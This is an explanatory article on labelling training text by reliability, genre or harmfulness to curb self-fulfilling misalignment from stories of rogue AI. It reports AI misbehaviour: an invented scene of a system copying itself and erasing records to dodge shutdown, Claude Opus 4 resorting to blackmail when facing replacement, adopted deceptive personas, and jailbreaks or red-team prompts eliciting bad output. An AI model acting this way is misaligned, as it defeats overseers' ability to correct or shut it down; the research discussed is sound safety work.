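# Labelling training text by reliability, genre and fiction: can a language model learn from bad text without adopting it?

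## Document labels, and the worry about stories of rogue AI

A document label is a marker that developers add to a piece of text before they train a language model on it, recording something such as which website the text came from or whether it is fiction. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of writing in which encyclopaedia articles sit beside jokes, abuse, honest mistakes and novels. The model usually receives all of this text unlabelled. Some researchers want to label the worst of it instead of deleting it, so that a model can learn what the text contains without copying it. Much of the recent interest in the idea comes from the worry that stories and essays about AI systems turning on people may teach AI systems to do the same.

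### How a model learns from unlabelled text

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model then estimates each token from the ones before it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the standard formula for the probability of a text x made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ:

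p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens in the training text more probable, whether or not the text is true. If a false sentence appears often enough, a model that predicts it scores better than one that does not. Even a well-trained model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives a little probability to Melbourne, Sydney and other wrong cities.

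Unlabelled text still carries clues to who is speaking, in its spelling, tone and layout, and a model that picks up on them predicts better. One can write the ideal prediction as a weighted average over the possible sources, c:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(c | text so far) × p(next token | text so far, c)

The first factor is a guess about the source, and the second is what that source would be likely to write next. A good predictor has to approximate this sum, even though nobody programs it in. After the words "The moon landing was", the continuation depends heavily on whether the text comes from an encyclopaedia or a conspiracy forum, and four words are not enough to tell. A label in front of the text supplies c, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

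Small changes to a text can change the model's guess about its source. When Keskar and colleagues used their model to rank the likely sources of "Global warming is a lie.", a forum for unpopular opinions came first. Without the full stop, a forum where people explain things in simple terms came first. The researchers warn against treating such a ranking as a measure of truth, since the model has learned only which statements tend to appear in which places.

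Two further stages usually follow pretraining. Midtraining uses a smaller, chosen body of text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good output). Nearly all the text comes before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their research models on 500 billion tokens of general web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Post-training used roughly 4 billion tokens, mostly example conversations, and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

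### Four labels on one passage

Consider an invented passage:

> At 02:14 the operator sent the shutdown command. The system had already copied itself to a second server, and it erased the record of the transfer before anyone could read it.

This passage could come from a thriller, an incident report or a hypothetical case in a research paper. Each label below narrows the possibilities in a different way.

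| Label before the passage | What the model can take from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Web address: nightshift-stories.example | The passage belongs with other text from the same site and probably resembles it | Whether the events happened, since a story site may also carry interviews and news |
| Reliability: low | The claims in the passage are a poor guide to the facts | Why they are poor: the author may have been inventing, lying or simply wrong |
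| Genre: thriller | Which conventions apply, and what sort of text is likely to come next | How much of the technical background is accurate |
| Fiction: yes | The author does not assert that these events took place | Whether real AI systems behave like this, and whether they should |

None of the four labels records whether the conduct in a passage is harmful, and harmfulness varies independently of what they do record. A comic novel about a kitchen robot is harmless fiction, and an accurate news report of a stabbing is reliable text that describes harm. Tice and colleagues point out that writing about misbehaving AI ranges from science fiction to technical papers, such as safety papers on how a model might evade shutdown. A fiction label would therefore miss a good part of the text that causes the worry. A reliability rating might even be counterproductive, because a safety paper deserves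 a high rating, which could strengthen a model's expectation that AI systems act as the paper describes.

### From control codes to MeCo

Markers of this sort predate the worry about rogue AI. Keskar and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, built CTRL in 2019 to give users more say over what a model writes. It had 1.63 billion parameters and learned from 140 gigabytes of text. At the start of every stretch of that text stood a control code for its source or type, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror, and many web pages also carried their full address. The formula changes only in that the code c now appears in every term:

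p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

To use the model, a person supplies a code and perhaps a few opening words. The model continued "A knife" with a scream and a spider with tears in its eyes under the Horror code, and with a satisfied customer and a rating of four under the Reviews code. Web addresses worked as codes too, including ones the researchers had made up. Given an invented CNN link about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair when the link was dated 2007, and about Donald Trump and Theresa May when it was dated 2018.

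The 2007 article shows that a label for a reputable source can lead a model to copy that source's style without ensuring accuracy. The article read like a CNN report, but it was false, because the date in the link was 20 September and Blair had left office that June.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used the method for a different purpose, to help the model learn faster. Their example is Tim Cook, then chief executive of Apple, who is the subject of both memes ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") and biographies on the web. People take the source into account when they read these texts, but ordinary pretraining treats them as equivalent samples. The paper's method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), puts each document's web domain in front of its text to help the model distinguish them.

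For the first 90 per cent of training, MeCo puts each document's domain name in front of it, and the model learns to predict the document but not the name. The last 10 per cent, the cooldown, uses documents without labels, because people do not normally type a web address before asking a question. When Gao and colleagues kept the labels to the end and then tested the model without them, it averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, against 55.7 for an ordinary model and 56.7 for MeCo. A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched an ordinary model of the same size trained on 240 billion.

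The labels still affected the model's answers after the cooldown. It answered 60.9 per cent of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site came before each question, and 53.6 per cent when the address was that of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts.

As a check in the same paper, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string of characters, and the average score stayed at 56.7. A random string can show a model which documents belong together, but not which group is more trustworthy. The model would have to work that out from the documents themselves, if it does so at all. The gain in efficiency is therefore weak evidence that a model discounts what it learns from a joke site.

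### Self-fulfilling misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that the people responsible for it did not intend. In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher writing as TurnTrout (2025), argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training text itself might be a cause. He suggested that a powerful model which learns to predict essays about the bad goals of powerful models becomes more likely to adopt such goals. Self-fulfilling misalignment, in this sense, is misaligned behaviour caused by training text that describes AI as behaving that way. The term does not cover a model that deceives people because deception earned it rewards in post-training, although that model is also misaligned.

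In the simplest demonstration, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (*Taken out of context*, 2023) fine-tuned language models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then gave the model a prompt that named Pangolin and asked a question in English, and checked whether it replied in German.

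After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020) performed the chatbots' tasks at most 6 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With about 300 paraphrases of each description instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the figure rose to 17 per cent, still without any worked examples of the tasks. In a harder version, the prompt left out Pangolin's name and referred only to the assistant made by "Latent", an equally fictitious company, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best average across the seven tasks was 9 per cent, although with one wording of the prompt GPT-3 models did answer in German most of the time.

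Training on a description of how an AI behaves can therefore sometimes make a model behave that way, at least in a small experiment. Answering in German is very different from resisting shutdown, and GPT-3 already knew German. But the role of paraphrase suggests the result may be relevant to stories of rogue AI, which the web tells in thousands of different ways.

Berglund and colleagues also tested source labels. They put the name of an invented news outlet, TechNews or BusinessNews, before descriptions of 60 chatbots, and had the two outlets disagree. Other training examples, with no outlet named, gave the correct description for 40 of the chatbots. When TechNews was correct for three quarters of those 40, the model gave TechNews's description for the remaining 20 chatbots 92 per cent of the time, so it had learned from the training data which source to favour. The test measured only recall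 of descriptions, however, and early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

Evidence from commercial systems is more striking but harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, cited in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training. Anthropic thought the likely cause was its own published transcripts of an experiment on deception. One early version referred to Jones Foods, a chicken producer that exists only in that experiment. The transcripts were research records, not novels, which is another reason to treat fictionality and harmfulness separately.

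Claude Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail in a test where it faced replacement. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now mainly blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." But in the technical post behind that statement, Anthropic attributes the behaviour mostly to gaps in its safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chat and had not prepared the model to act on its own with software tools. On this account, Claude had learned from stories in its pretraining text to expect an AI to behave this way, and it fell back on that expectation in an unfamiliar setting because post-training had not replaced it.

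Turner called the problem "pretty hypothetical" when he spoke to Transformer, though he thought the mechanism was probably real. One objection is that a model can evidently pick up self-preservation from stories with no AI in them. Researchers can estimate which training documents most influenced a given output. For a reply in which an AI preferred to keep running, the top document was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but Bronson Schoen, replying to Turner, pointed out that the second-ranked document was a scene of a man facing a snake in the wild. Stories about AI might still add the expectation that an AI acts this way. Tice and colleagues have since tested that possibility by pretraining models on different amounts of such text, and found an effect.

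Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about AI risk, feared that people would use the theory to silence warnings about AI. In response, Turner added a notice saying that the place to intervene is in training, not in human conversation. He also thought self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of training tokens.

Developers still have to choose what to do about text that already exists, and the choice depends on whether a language model can learn from bad text without adopting it. Advocates of labelling, one of the remedies Turner listed, believe that it can if developers mark the text in training and afterwards run the model under a good label or none. Critics reply that the model still acquires the behaviour, that a prompt may bring it back, and that somebody has to label the documents correctly in the first place. Others would rather change the mix of text, for instance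 by adding accounts of AI behaving well, or rely on post-training, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a much stronger influence on alignment than pretraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a report from March 2026, gives some early support to this last view. It describes a model whose midtraining included stories of misaligned AI, and the effects tended to disappear once further training had taught the model to reason.

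## The case for labelling harmful text instead of removing it

Deleting harmful training text is the simplest remedy, and most developers already delete a little, with filters for particular web addresses or explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). People who favour labels think deleting much more would be a mistake. They argue that a model which reads harmful text under a label keeps the knowledge in it and learns to recognise more of the same kind. The model may also extend the category to similar documents that nobody labelled.

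### What deletion costs

*A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024), a post by the AI alignment writer Roger Dearnaley, imagines a training set so thoroughly filtered that every person and machine in it acts for the good of all humanity. A model trained on it would have no bad conduct to copy, but it would also know nothing about real people. Dearnaley feared that if the model met real people, it might take them for impostors or try to change their nature. Dearnaley therefore wanted to keep passages such as one in which a starving man takes a carving knife to the park at night and stops a wealthy-looking stranger. A model that understands people should be able to predict what the man says next.

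In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added practical objections to filtering. Good text is already scarce, and earlier studies had found that heavy filtering weakens a model and can amplify social biases.

Deleting stories of rogue AI may also remove knowledge that models need for alignment research. Replying to TurnTrout's post, the forum user Raemon hoped to use slightly superhuman AI systems to align much stronger ones, and did not see how they could do so without knowing how alignment fails. TurnTrout answered that he did not mind a model learning that deception exists, but that training it on the statement that AI deceives might make it deceive.

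Some evidence suggests that training on bad text helps a model recognise it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models pretrained on more toxic text were better at telling it from harmless text, and that their internal representation of toxicity was more separate from other features. These models wrote more toxic text at first, but standard detoxification methods then worked better on them, unless the share of toxic training text was too high. This supports keeping bad text, but it doesn't show that labels help, because the experiments varied the amount of toxic text and not its labelling.

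Deletion may also do less damage to a model's ability to recognise harmful text if it is precise enough. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text from pretraining and then taught models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. Deleting whole documents made the refusals harder to teach, as advocates of labels would expect, but deleting only the medical tokens made them easier. The researchers' explanation is that the model then only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. They did not expect this to work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also occur in harmless writing. Stories of rogue AI probably have the same problem, since "server" and "shutdown" are common words.

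### Turner's proposal and the trouble with filters

Turner proposes using conditional training, which Korbak and colleagues had tested on more ordinary problems. Developers label the training text with control tokens, which are special symbols in the model's vocabulary, and later include the desired token in the model's input when it generates text. Turner would put one token on text that stereotypes AI as bad and a second on all other text, then run the deployed model with the second token. The invented passage about a system that copies itself to a second server would get the first token whether it came from a thriller or an incident report.

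Turner argues for labelling harmful text instead of deleting it because filtering is fragile. The evidence comes from *Gradient Routing*, a paper Turner helped to write, in which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a very small language model, with 28 million parameters, on simple machine-written children's stories. They treated every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland as text to remove, which was a fifth of the data. To measure the filter's effect, they trained a model on only the other stories and checked how much worse it was at predicting forest stories. They then repeated the test with incomplete labels, so that some forest stories stayed in the training data. By Turner's account, missing 10 per cent of the forest stories, or only 2 per cent of all the training stories, removed about three quarters of the filter's effect.

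A filter for stereotypes about AI would surely miss some too, since it cannot rely on a keyword such as "tree". *DETER* (2026), a more recent paper on medical text, likewise warns that a classifier's misses leave unwanted documents in ordinary pretraining. Its experiments also show that a small amount of text can undo a filter's effect. The largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after further training on about 100,000 tokens of them, roughly the length of a novel.

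These findings support labelling less than they seem to, because they are about what a model can predict. A model trained on labelled text can predict the unwanted text from the start, since it has read all of it. A harmful document that goes undetected also does damage under labelling. If every document without the bad token gets the good one, the model learns an undetected story about a scheming AI under the good token, which the developer will use in deployment. Labelling has an advantage here only if the model treats that story like the similar stories marked bad.

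Cloud and colleagues did see something like this with gradient routing, which leaves the text unchanged but controls which of the model's parameters learn from it. For the forest stories, they added extra neurons, steered the learning from forest-related tokens towards them, and deleted them after training. When labels were incomplete, this removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did, though it also made the model worse at other stories. In a larger model, they routed the learning for a single word, "California", to one position in the network's internal state. That position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though the researchers hadn't routed those words there.

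Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Features in the chosen part of the network also help predict related text, which leaves less error to correct elsewhere, so training does not build the same features again. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a later version of the technique. This version removed biology learned from Wikipedia with less loss of the model's other knowledge than filtering caused, and it still worked when some labels were wrong.

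Sorting text by label does not guarantee absorption, however. Cloud and colleagues also tried a design with one module for forest stories and another for everything else, with only one active at a time. It failed when some forest stories were unlabelled, because the ordinary module learned about forests from them. A control token leaves the whole network active on every document, so absorption is conceivable. But the method does not force the model to store what it learns from an unlabelled story with what it learned under the bad token, and Cloud and colleagues did not test labels written into the text.

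### A new symbol for the assistant

Alex Cloud, first author of *Gradient Routing*, had a related idea, which Turner included among the possible remedies. The developer invents a new symbol for the assistant and uses it only in text that the developer controls. By the time post-training begins, the words "AI" and "assistant" have appeared in countless contexts in the model's training data, including stories about HAL 9000. A new symbol would have no such associations, and the model would learn its meaning only from the developer's text. The stories could stay in the training data as stories about something other than the assistant. This has a real advantage over labelling, because nobody would need to find all the stories.

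The weakness, I would say, is one of description.

The developer eventually has to explain what the symbol refers to. An honest explanation would describe a language model that answers questions and that people can switch off, and many of the stories describe an AI the same way. A capable model may therefore connect the symbol with the AIs in the stories. Even GPT-3 occasionally combined facts from separate documents in the Pangolin experiment. A test with a new symbol followed in 2026.

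Dearnaley's "Bitter Lesson" post had suggested something similar in July 2024. The training text would show people behaving as badly as they really do, but it would also include a well-behaved AI whose words always appeared between a pair of AI tags. A different pair would mark where the AI quoted a person. After training, the developer would lock the model into the AI role, so that it could describe a robber without speaking as one. Dearnaley wanted to build the whole training set this way from synthetic text, whereas Cloud's symbol requires new text only about the assistant. Building the whole set would take a vast amount of work, though AI could do most of it.

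### Labels for date and source

An earlier proposal used labels that pass no judgement on the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model that only predicts text could safely do useful work, such as alignment research, if it were made to predict what a competent human author would write. The danger is that the model predicts some other author instead. When the researchers had a GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI, it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". A more capable model might attribute an unusually good piece of research to a powerful AI with bad intentions, and then predict what that AI would write.

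Fiction and jokes are a milder form of the same problem. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious work or of an April Fools' post. Hubinger and colleagues proposed labelling all training text with its date and web address, so that a developer could later prompt the model for a text from a particular site on a particular day, making a parody less likely. They would insert the labels at random points in a document, between special opening and closing markers. A developer could then stop the model mid-text, insert the opening marker, and see the model's prediction of where the text came from.

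The scheme depends on the labels being true. A model trained on some false dates might treat later dates as unreliable, so Hubinger and colleagues wanted developers to commit publicly to using genuine metadata. They thought developers should still be able to use an invented label after training, such as a future date, as long as the training data contained none. They also acknowledged that a web address is only one more observation, which somebody could have faked.

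Informal tests by Hubinger and colleagues suggest that models of the time used dates rather erratically. A GPT-3.5 model often classified a newspaper excerpt as inauthentic if it carried a date after 2022, but as authentic if the date was earlier. Yet it might also classify the same excerpt as authentic with the date 2100, and it did not flag a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues still expected confusion between fact and fiction to be a minor problem in the long run, because more and better labels would solve it.

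### How conditional training works

Turner and Dearnaley both drew on an experiment by Korbak and colleagues. The experiment used three kinds of unwanted text that a program can easily detect: toxic language, personal data such as names and email addresses, and Python code that breaks PEP 8, the language's official style guide.

1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and score each one. For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic.
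2. Set a threshold. A sentence counted as good if its toxicity probability was no higher than 0.00056, which is very strict. For personal data and code style, a single detected item made a sentence or line bad.
3. Put a control token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence. The researchers left a random 1 per cent of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability.
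4. Train the model on all of the text, including the control tokens.
5. To generate text, start with the good token, and set the probability of the bad token to zero at every step.

Write s₁ to sₙ for the sentences of a document and c₁ to cₙ for their control tokens. Ordinary pretraining maximises log p(s₁, …, sₙ), added up over all documents. Filtering maximises the same quantity but drops every document whose average score is too poor. Korbak and colleagues keep every document and maximise

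log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ)

which one can split into two sums:

Σ log p(cᵢ | everything before it) + Σ log p(sᵢ | cᵢ and everything before it)

The right-hand sum trains the model to write sentences that fit their token, and the left-hand sum trains it to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. MeCo models don't learn an equivalent prediction, because they are never trained to predict the domain name.

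As a hypothetical example, suppose that a comment thread has turned nasty and the model estimates a 60 per cent chance that the next sentence will be bad. At such a point, half of bad sentences and 1 per cent of good ones are insults. An ordinary model would produce an insult with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 30 per cent. With the good token in place, the probability is 1 per cent. The model has still learned to predict insults, but with the token it generates text using only its predictions for good sentences.

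### What Korbak and colleagues found

The models had 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), and each learned from 3.32 billion tokens. That is tiny by current standards. The models in which Tice and colleagues later tested Turner's hypothesis have 6.9 billion parameters, about 55 times as many. The subject matter was also far from rogue AI, and nobody asked the models what sort of thing an AI is. No label marked fiction or falsehood, so the results don't show whether a model comes to believe a false sentence that it reads under the bad token.

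The method worked very well on toxicity. The researchers used Detoxify to score 4,096 samples from each model. The average score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one with control tokens, roughly a thirteenth as much. Detoxify had also supplied the training labels, so any abuse it overlooks would be missing from both the labels and the score.

The models trained on labelled text lost little ability. They were slightly better than ordinary models at guessing the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, they came closer to the ordinary models' results than any alternative did. Their output was somewhat less varied.

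Filtering worked better than conditional training for code. It produced fewer style violations, and it was the only method to match ordinary pretraining on a set of programming problems when the model had 100 attempts at each. But for both code and personal data, filtering did worst of all the methods at matching the predictions of a much more capable OpenAI model.

The comparison between labelling and filtering is not quite fair, because the filter removed whole documents while the control tokens labelled single sentences. The filter therefore discarded harmless sentences along with bad ones, and left bad sentences in the documents it kept. Korbak and colleagues found that control tokens worked substantially better on sentences than on documents, so some of the advantage over filtering may come from labelling at the sentence level. A filter that removed single sentences would have been a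 fairer comparison.

Labels also worked better when they were introduced earlier in pretraining. For personal data, the score was 0.0013 with control tokens throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with them only in the second half, and 0.0023 with them only in the last tenth. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports a similar benefit from starting early with other kinds of safety data.

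Korbak and colleagues then attacked the models with prompts that another language model wrote to draw out bad text. Over ten rounds, it based new prompts on the most successful earlier ones. On toxicity and personal data, the labelled models' average score stayed as much as ten times lower than the ordinary models', but it rose from round to round with no sign of levelling off. For personal data, the single most effective prompt against the labelled model drew out more than the most effective one against the ordinary model. A list of similar email addresses drew 0.058 items per character from the labelled model, even though it was running under the good token, while the word "Twitter" followed by a colon drew 0.036 from the ordinary model.

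### From rudeness to deceit

Dearnaley read these results as grounds for optimism in *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* (2023), where P(DOOM) is the probability of an AI catastrophe. The post proposes tags for deceit, power-seeking and criminality, and for types of document such as fiction, research and opinion. By choosing the tags, a developer could allow invented details in a novel but forbid them in a medical answer. Dearnaley assumed that the method would also work for larger models and more abstract behaviour, which Korbak and colleagues had not tested. Later researchers have tried harmfulness tags on larger models.

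Before each sentence, the model assigns a probability to the deceit tag. Software sets this probability to zero, but a developer can record the original value first. Dearnaley compares this record to a warning light, which would show when a conversation was pushing the model towards deceit. The recorded probability would reveal only the kinds of deceit that the model had learned to connect with the tag.

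Dearnaley also thought that labelling old text would be easier than catching an AI while it is deceiving someone. The classifier only has to spot lies that people have already told, and those people cannot change their behaviour to get past it, whereas an AI trained against a lie detector might learn to lie more subtly. Dearnaley conceded that the method would probably not extend to systems clever enough to invent new kinds of misconduct, and that skilled attackers would be hard to keep out.

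One reader objected that a model that can never produce bad text could not warn anyone of a danger. Dearnaley replied that the tag should go on lies, not on accurate reports of lies, so the model could still say that someone else was lying. This reply does not work for Turner, who also worries about sincere essays on how AI might deceive people. If those essays carry the bad token, a model that always runs under the good token may be reluctant to discuss the risks of AI, even when a user asks and the warning is true.

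## The case that labels only move the problem

Critics of labelling argue that it gains the developer little, because a model that reads a story about a scheming AI still acquires the behaviour, even if a token marks the story as bad. They also argue that the model can guess a label nobody has given it, that a sharply defined category of bad text may be easier to call up all at once, and that the difficult judgements pass to whoever writes the labels.

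### The behaviour stays in the model

In an online discussion of their results, Korbak and colleagues said that their models tended to write toxic text when given the bad token. They added that the token was not reserved for abusive sentences, because they had given the good token to only about the safest 5 per cent of sentences and the bad token to all the rest. A developer who limited the bad token to vile sentences would presumably get more toxic text from it.

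Anyone who can insert the bad token can therefore trigger bad behaviour. A reader of *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* feared that a bug or a leak of the model's parameters could trigger it and produce a "maximally misaligned" system. One suggestion in the discussion of Korbak and colleagues' results was to delete the token from the vocabulary and parameters just before release. Another was to block the direction in the network's internal state that corresponds to the token. Either step would make the bad behaviour harder to trigger, but the rest of the network would keep what it had learned from the bad text. Somebody with a copy of the parameters could probably train a replacement token.

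Defenders can answer that an ordinary model was trained on the same text and can produce the same abuse, but has no token to suppress it. Korbak and colleagues also propose a "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. If so, it is better to keep bad behaviour from becoming a model's default than to train it out later. They concede that they lack strong evidence for this, but they cite findings that language models forget their training data slowly, and that larger models forget it more slowly still.

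### The model can guess a missing label

Deleting the bad token does not help much if the model can work out from the prompt that it is in the middle of bad text. Write q for the prompt, y for the answer and c for the label. An ideal model that receives no label gives

p(y | q) = Σ p(c | q) × p(y | c, q)

This is the earlier formula for guessing the source of a text, applied to a whole answer. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, use the same decomposition to explain how models trained with labels behave without them. Bayes' rule gives the first factor:

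p(c | q) = p(q | c) × p(c) / Σ p(q | c′) × p(c′)

The denominator sums over all possible labels c′. A prompt that is common in bad text and rare elsewhere therefore pushes the model towards the bad label, even though nobody typed that label.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the bad text is all rogue-AI stories and makes up 5 per cent of the training text. The model misbehaves 60 per cent of the time when it continues bad text and 1 per cent of the time when it continues good text. For simplicity, the prompt changes only the model's guess about the label, not those two rates.

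With no label and a neutral prompt (one equally common in both kinds of text), the rate of misbehaviour is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4.0 per cent.

Now suppose the prompt is 20 times as likely to appear in rogue-AI stories as in other text. Perhaps the model reads that engineers will shut it down at midnight and that it has found their passwords. The bad label now has a weight of 0.05 × 20 = 1, against 0.95 for the good one, so the model gives the bad label a probability of 1/1.95, or 51 per cent. The rate of misbehaviour rises to 31 per cent.

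If the developer supplies the "good" label and the labellers made no mistakes, only one term of the sum remains, and the rate is 1 per cent for either prompt. But if the labellers wrongly marked 10 per cent of the bad text as good, 950 good documents and 5 bad ones out of every 1,000 carry that label. The suggestive prompt gives those 5 the weight of 100, so the model assigns a probability of 100/1,050 to being in a mislabelled story, and the rate rises to 6.6 per cent.

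| Prompt | No label | Good label, no errors | Good label, 10% of bad text mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 20 times likelier in bad text | 31% | 1.0% | 6.6% |
| 100 times likelier in bad text | 51% | 1.0% | 21% |

The mislabelled documents have little effect under a neutral prompt. A developer who tested the model only with everyday questions would see a figure of 1.3 per cent and might think the labels were nearly perfect.

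Even an innocuous prompt can have an effect. Tice and colleagues define a model's alignment prior as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws from when acting as a particular persona, before any post-training. An instruction to act as an AI assistant is part of q. If the AI characters in the training text mostly behave badly, that instruction may be enough to shift the sum towards misaligned behaviour.

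Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Higuchi and colleagues trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. For some of the models, half the training strings began with a label that fully identified the grammar, and the other half had blanks in its place. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string to complete. After five symbols, the models trained with full labels produced no grammatical strings, while models that had never seen a label did so 81 per cent of the time. After 25 symbols, the two kinds of model were about equal, at 83 and 82 per cent. Tests of the label-trained models' internal states found almost no usable information about the grammar after five symbols, which may explain the early failures.

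A model accustomed to labels might therefore react less to a short rogue-AI prompt than the 31 per cent in the example, because it is poor at guessing. This protection would be weak, since it would wear off as the conversation grew longer. It also may not apply to control tokens, because Korbak and colleagues trained their models to predict every control token from the text before it, whereas Higuchi and colleagues did not train theirs to predict the labels.

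The best reply to this complaint is to start the model under the good token and ban the bad one, so that it has nothing to guess. In the example, Dearnaley's warning light would then show 5 per cent for the neutral prompt and 51 per cent for the suggestive one, so the operator would at least know that something had changed. The ban is only as reliable as the labels, as the last column of the table shows.

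### The cooldown dilemma

Somebody also has to supply the good label whenever the model is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can insert the label without users seeing it, but a person who downloads the model can leave it out. MeCo prepares the model for unlabelled use by ending pretraining with a cooldown on unlabelled text. This creates a dilemma when the label is meant to prevent bad behaviour.

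If the cooldown uses the same mixture of good and bad text as the rest of pretraining, it trains the model to produce the sum in the formula. The default in the example then goes back to 4.0 per cent for the neutral prompt and 31 per cent for the suggestive one, as if the developer had never labelled anything. If the developer skips the cooldown, the model works badly without a label. The version that Gao and colleagues trained only on labelled text scored well below an ordinary model on standard tests.

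They also tried spreading the unlabelled text throughout training instead of saving it for the end. With a tenth of the text unlabelled, the average score was 56.4, close to MeCo's 56.7. The dilemma remains, because the unlabelled tenth still came from the full mixture.

The first half of the dilemma matters less when the operator controls the input. Gao and colleagues found that, even after the cooldown, MeCo models wrote much less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's address. The address also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model, but by less. An operator can therefore use a cooldown to protect the model's general ability and still prompt it with a good label, so only people who omit the label get the mixture.

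A cooldown on selected text might protect them too. The developer would label everything for most of pretraining, then finish on unlabelled text with the bad documents removed. The model could learn to treat a missing label like a label for good text. The developer would have to filter only the data for the last stretch of training, and the model would already have learned what it could from the rest.

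However, a filter that missed 10 per cent of the bad text would leave in the same documents that the labellers had wrongly marked as good, so the suggestive prompt would again produce misbehaviour 6.6 per cent of the time. Even that figure assumes the model changes its default completely during the cooldown. It may not, because the selected text would contain few scenes of an AI facing shutdown and so would do little to correct the model's expectations about them.

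Gao and colleagues did not test this. Their cooldowns used standard text, and they did not study how labels interact with post-training. That interaction matters because post-training is already rather like a selected cooldown, with many unlabelled examples of good behaviour. But there is some reason to be cautious about relying on it. Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes misalignment that seemed to have gone but often returned when prompts resembled the context in which the model had learned it.

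### The Waluigi effect

The Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's video games, is the supposed tendency of a model to become easier to push into the opposite of a good property after it has been trained to have that property. The idea draws heavily on fiction, where a character introduced as honest and helpful may really be so or may be a villain who is pretending, and the plot often depends on which. A model that has learned from such plots might treat a description of a perfect assistant as the opening of a story about betrayal.

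The forum user aggliu raised the effect in a reply to TurnTrout, as an objection to inventing a special symbol for the assistant. If a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) made the model act as the symbol's opposite, it might bring out all the bad behaviours together "in a single package". Aggliu thought the effect might be negligible, or that the symbol might be worth using anyway. The worry seems to apply even more to a bad token, because the developer deliberately trains the opposite and gives it a name.

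When asked for evidence, aggliu pointed to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in many other ways. This suggests that different kinds of bad behaviour are already connected inside a model. But emergent misalignment occurs without good and bad tokens, so we can't conclude from it that the tokens make things worse.

*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* argues that training a model towards a simple property will not make the opposite easier to draw out if the training data already contained both. Labelling meets this condition because it deliberately keeps both in the data. Politeness is probably simple enough for the argument to apply, but loyalty to what an operator really intended is much less simple and closer to what people fear losing.

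Dearnaley gives a more specific answer for villains who pretend to be honest. Their early lines look innocent, which can mislead a model, but well-labelled text would tag those lines as deceit from the start. A model running with the deceit tag banned would then be less likely to treat its own polite sentences as the start of a betrayal. This works only if the labeller has read to the end of the story. Separate tags for deceit, anger and power-seeking might also make it harder to trigger all three behaviours at once, although the model could still connect them.

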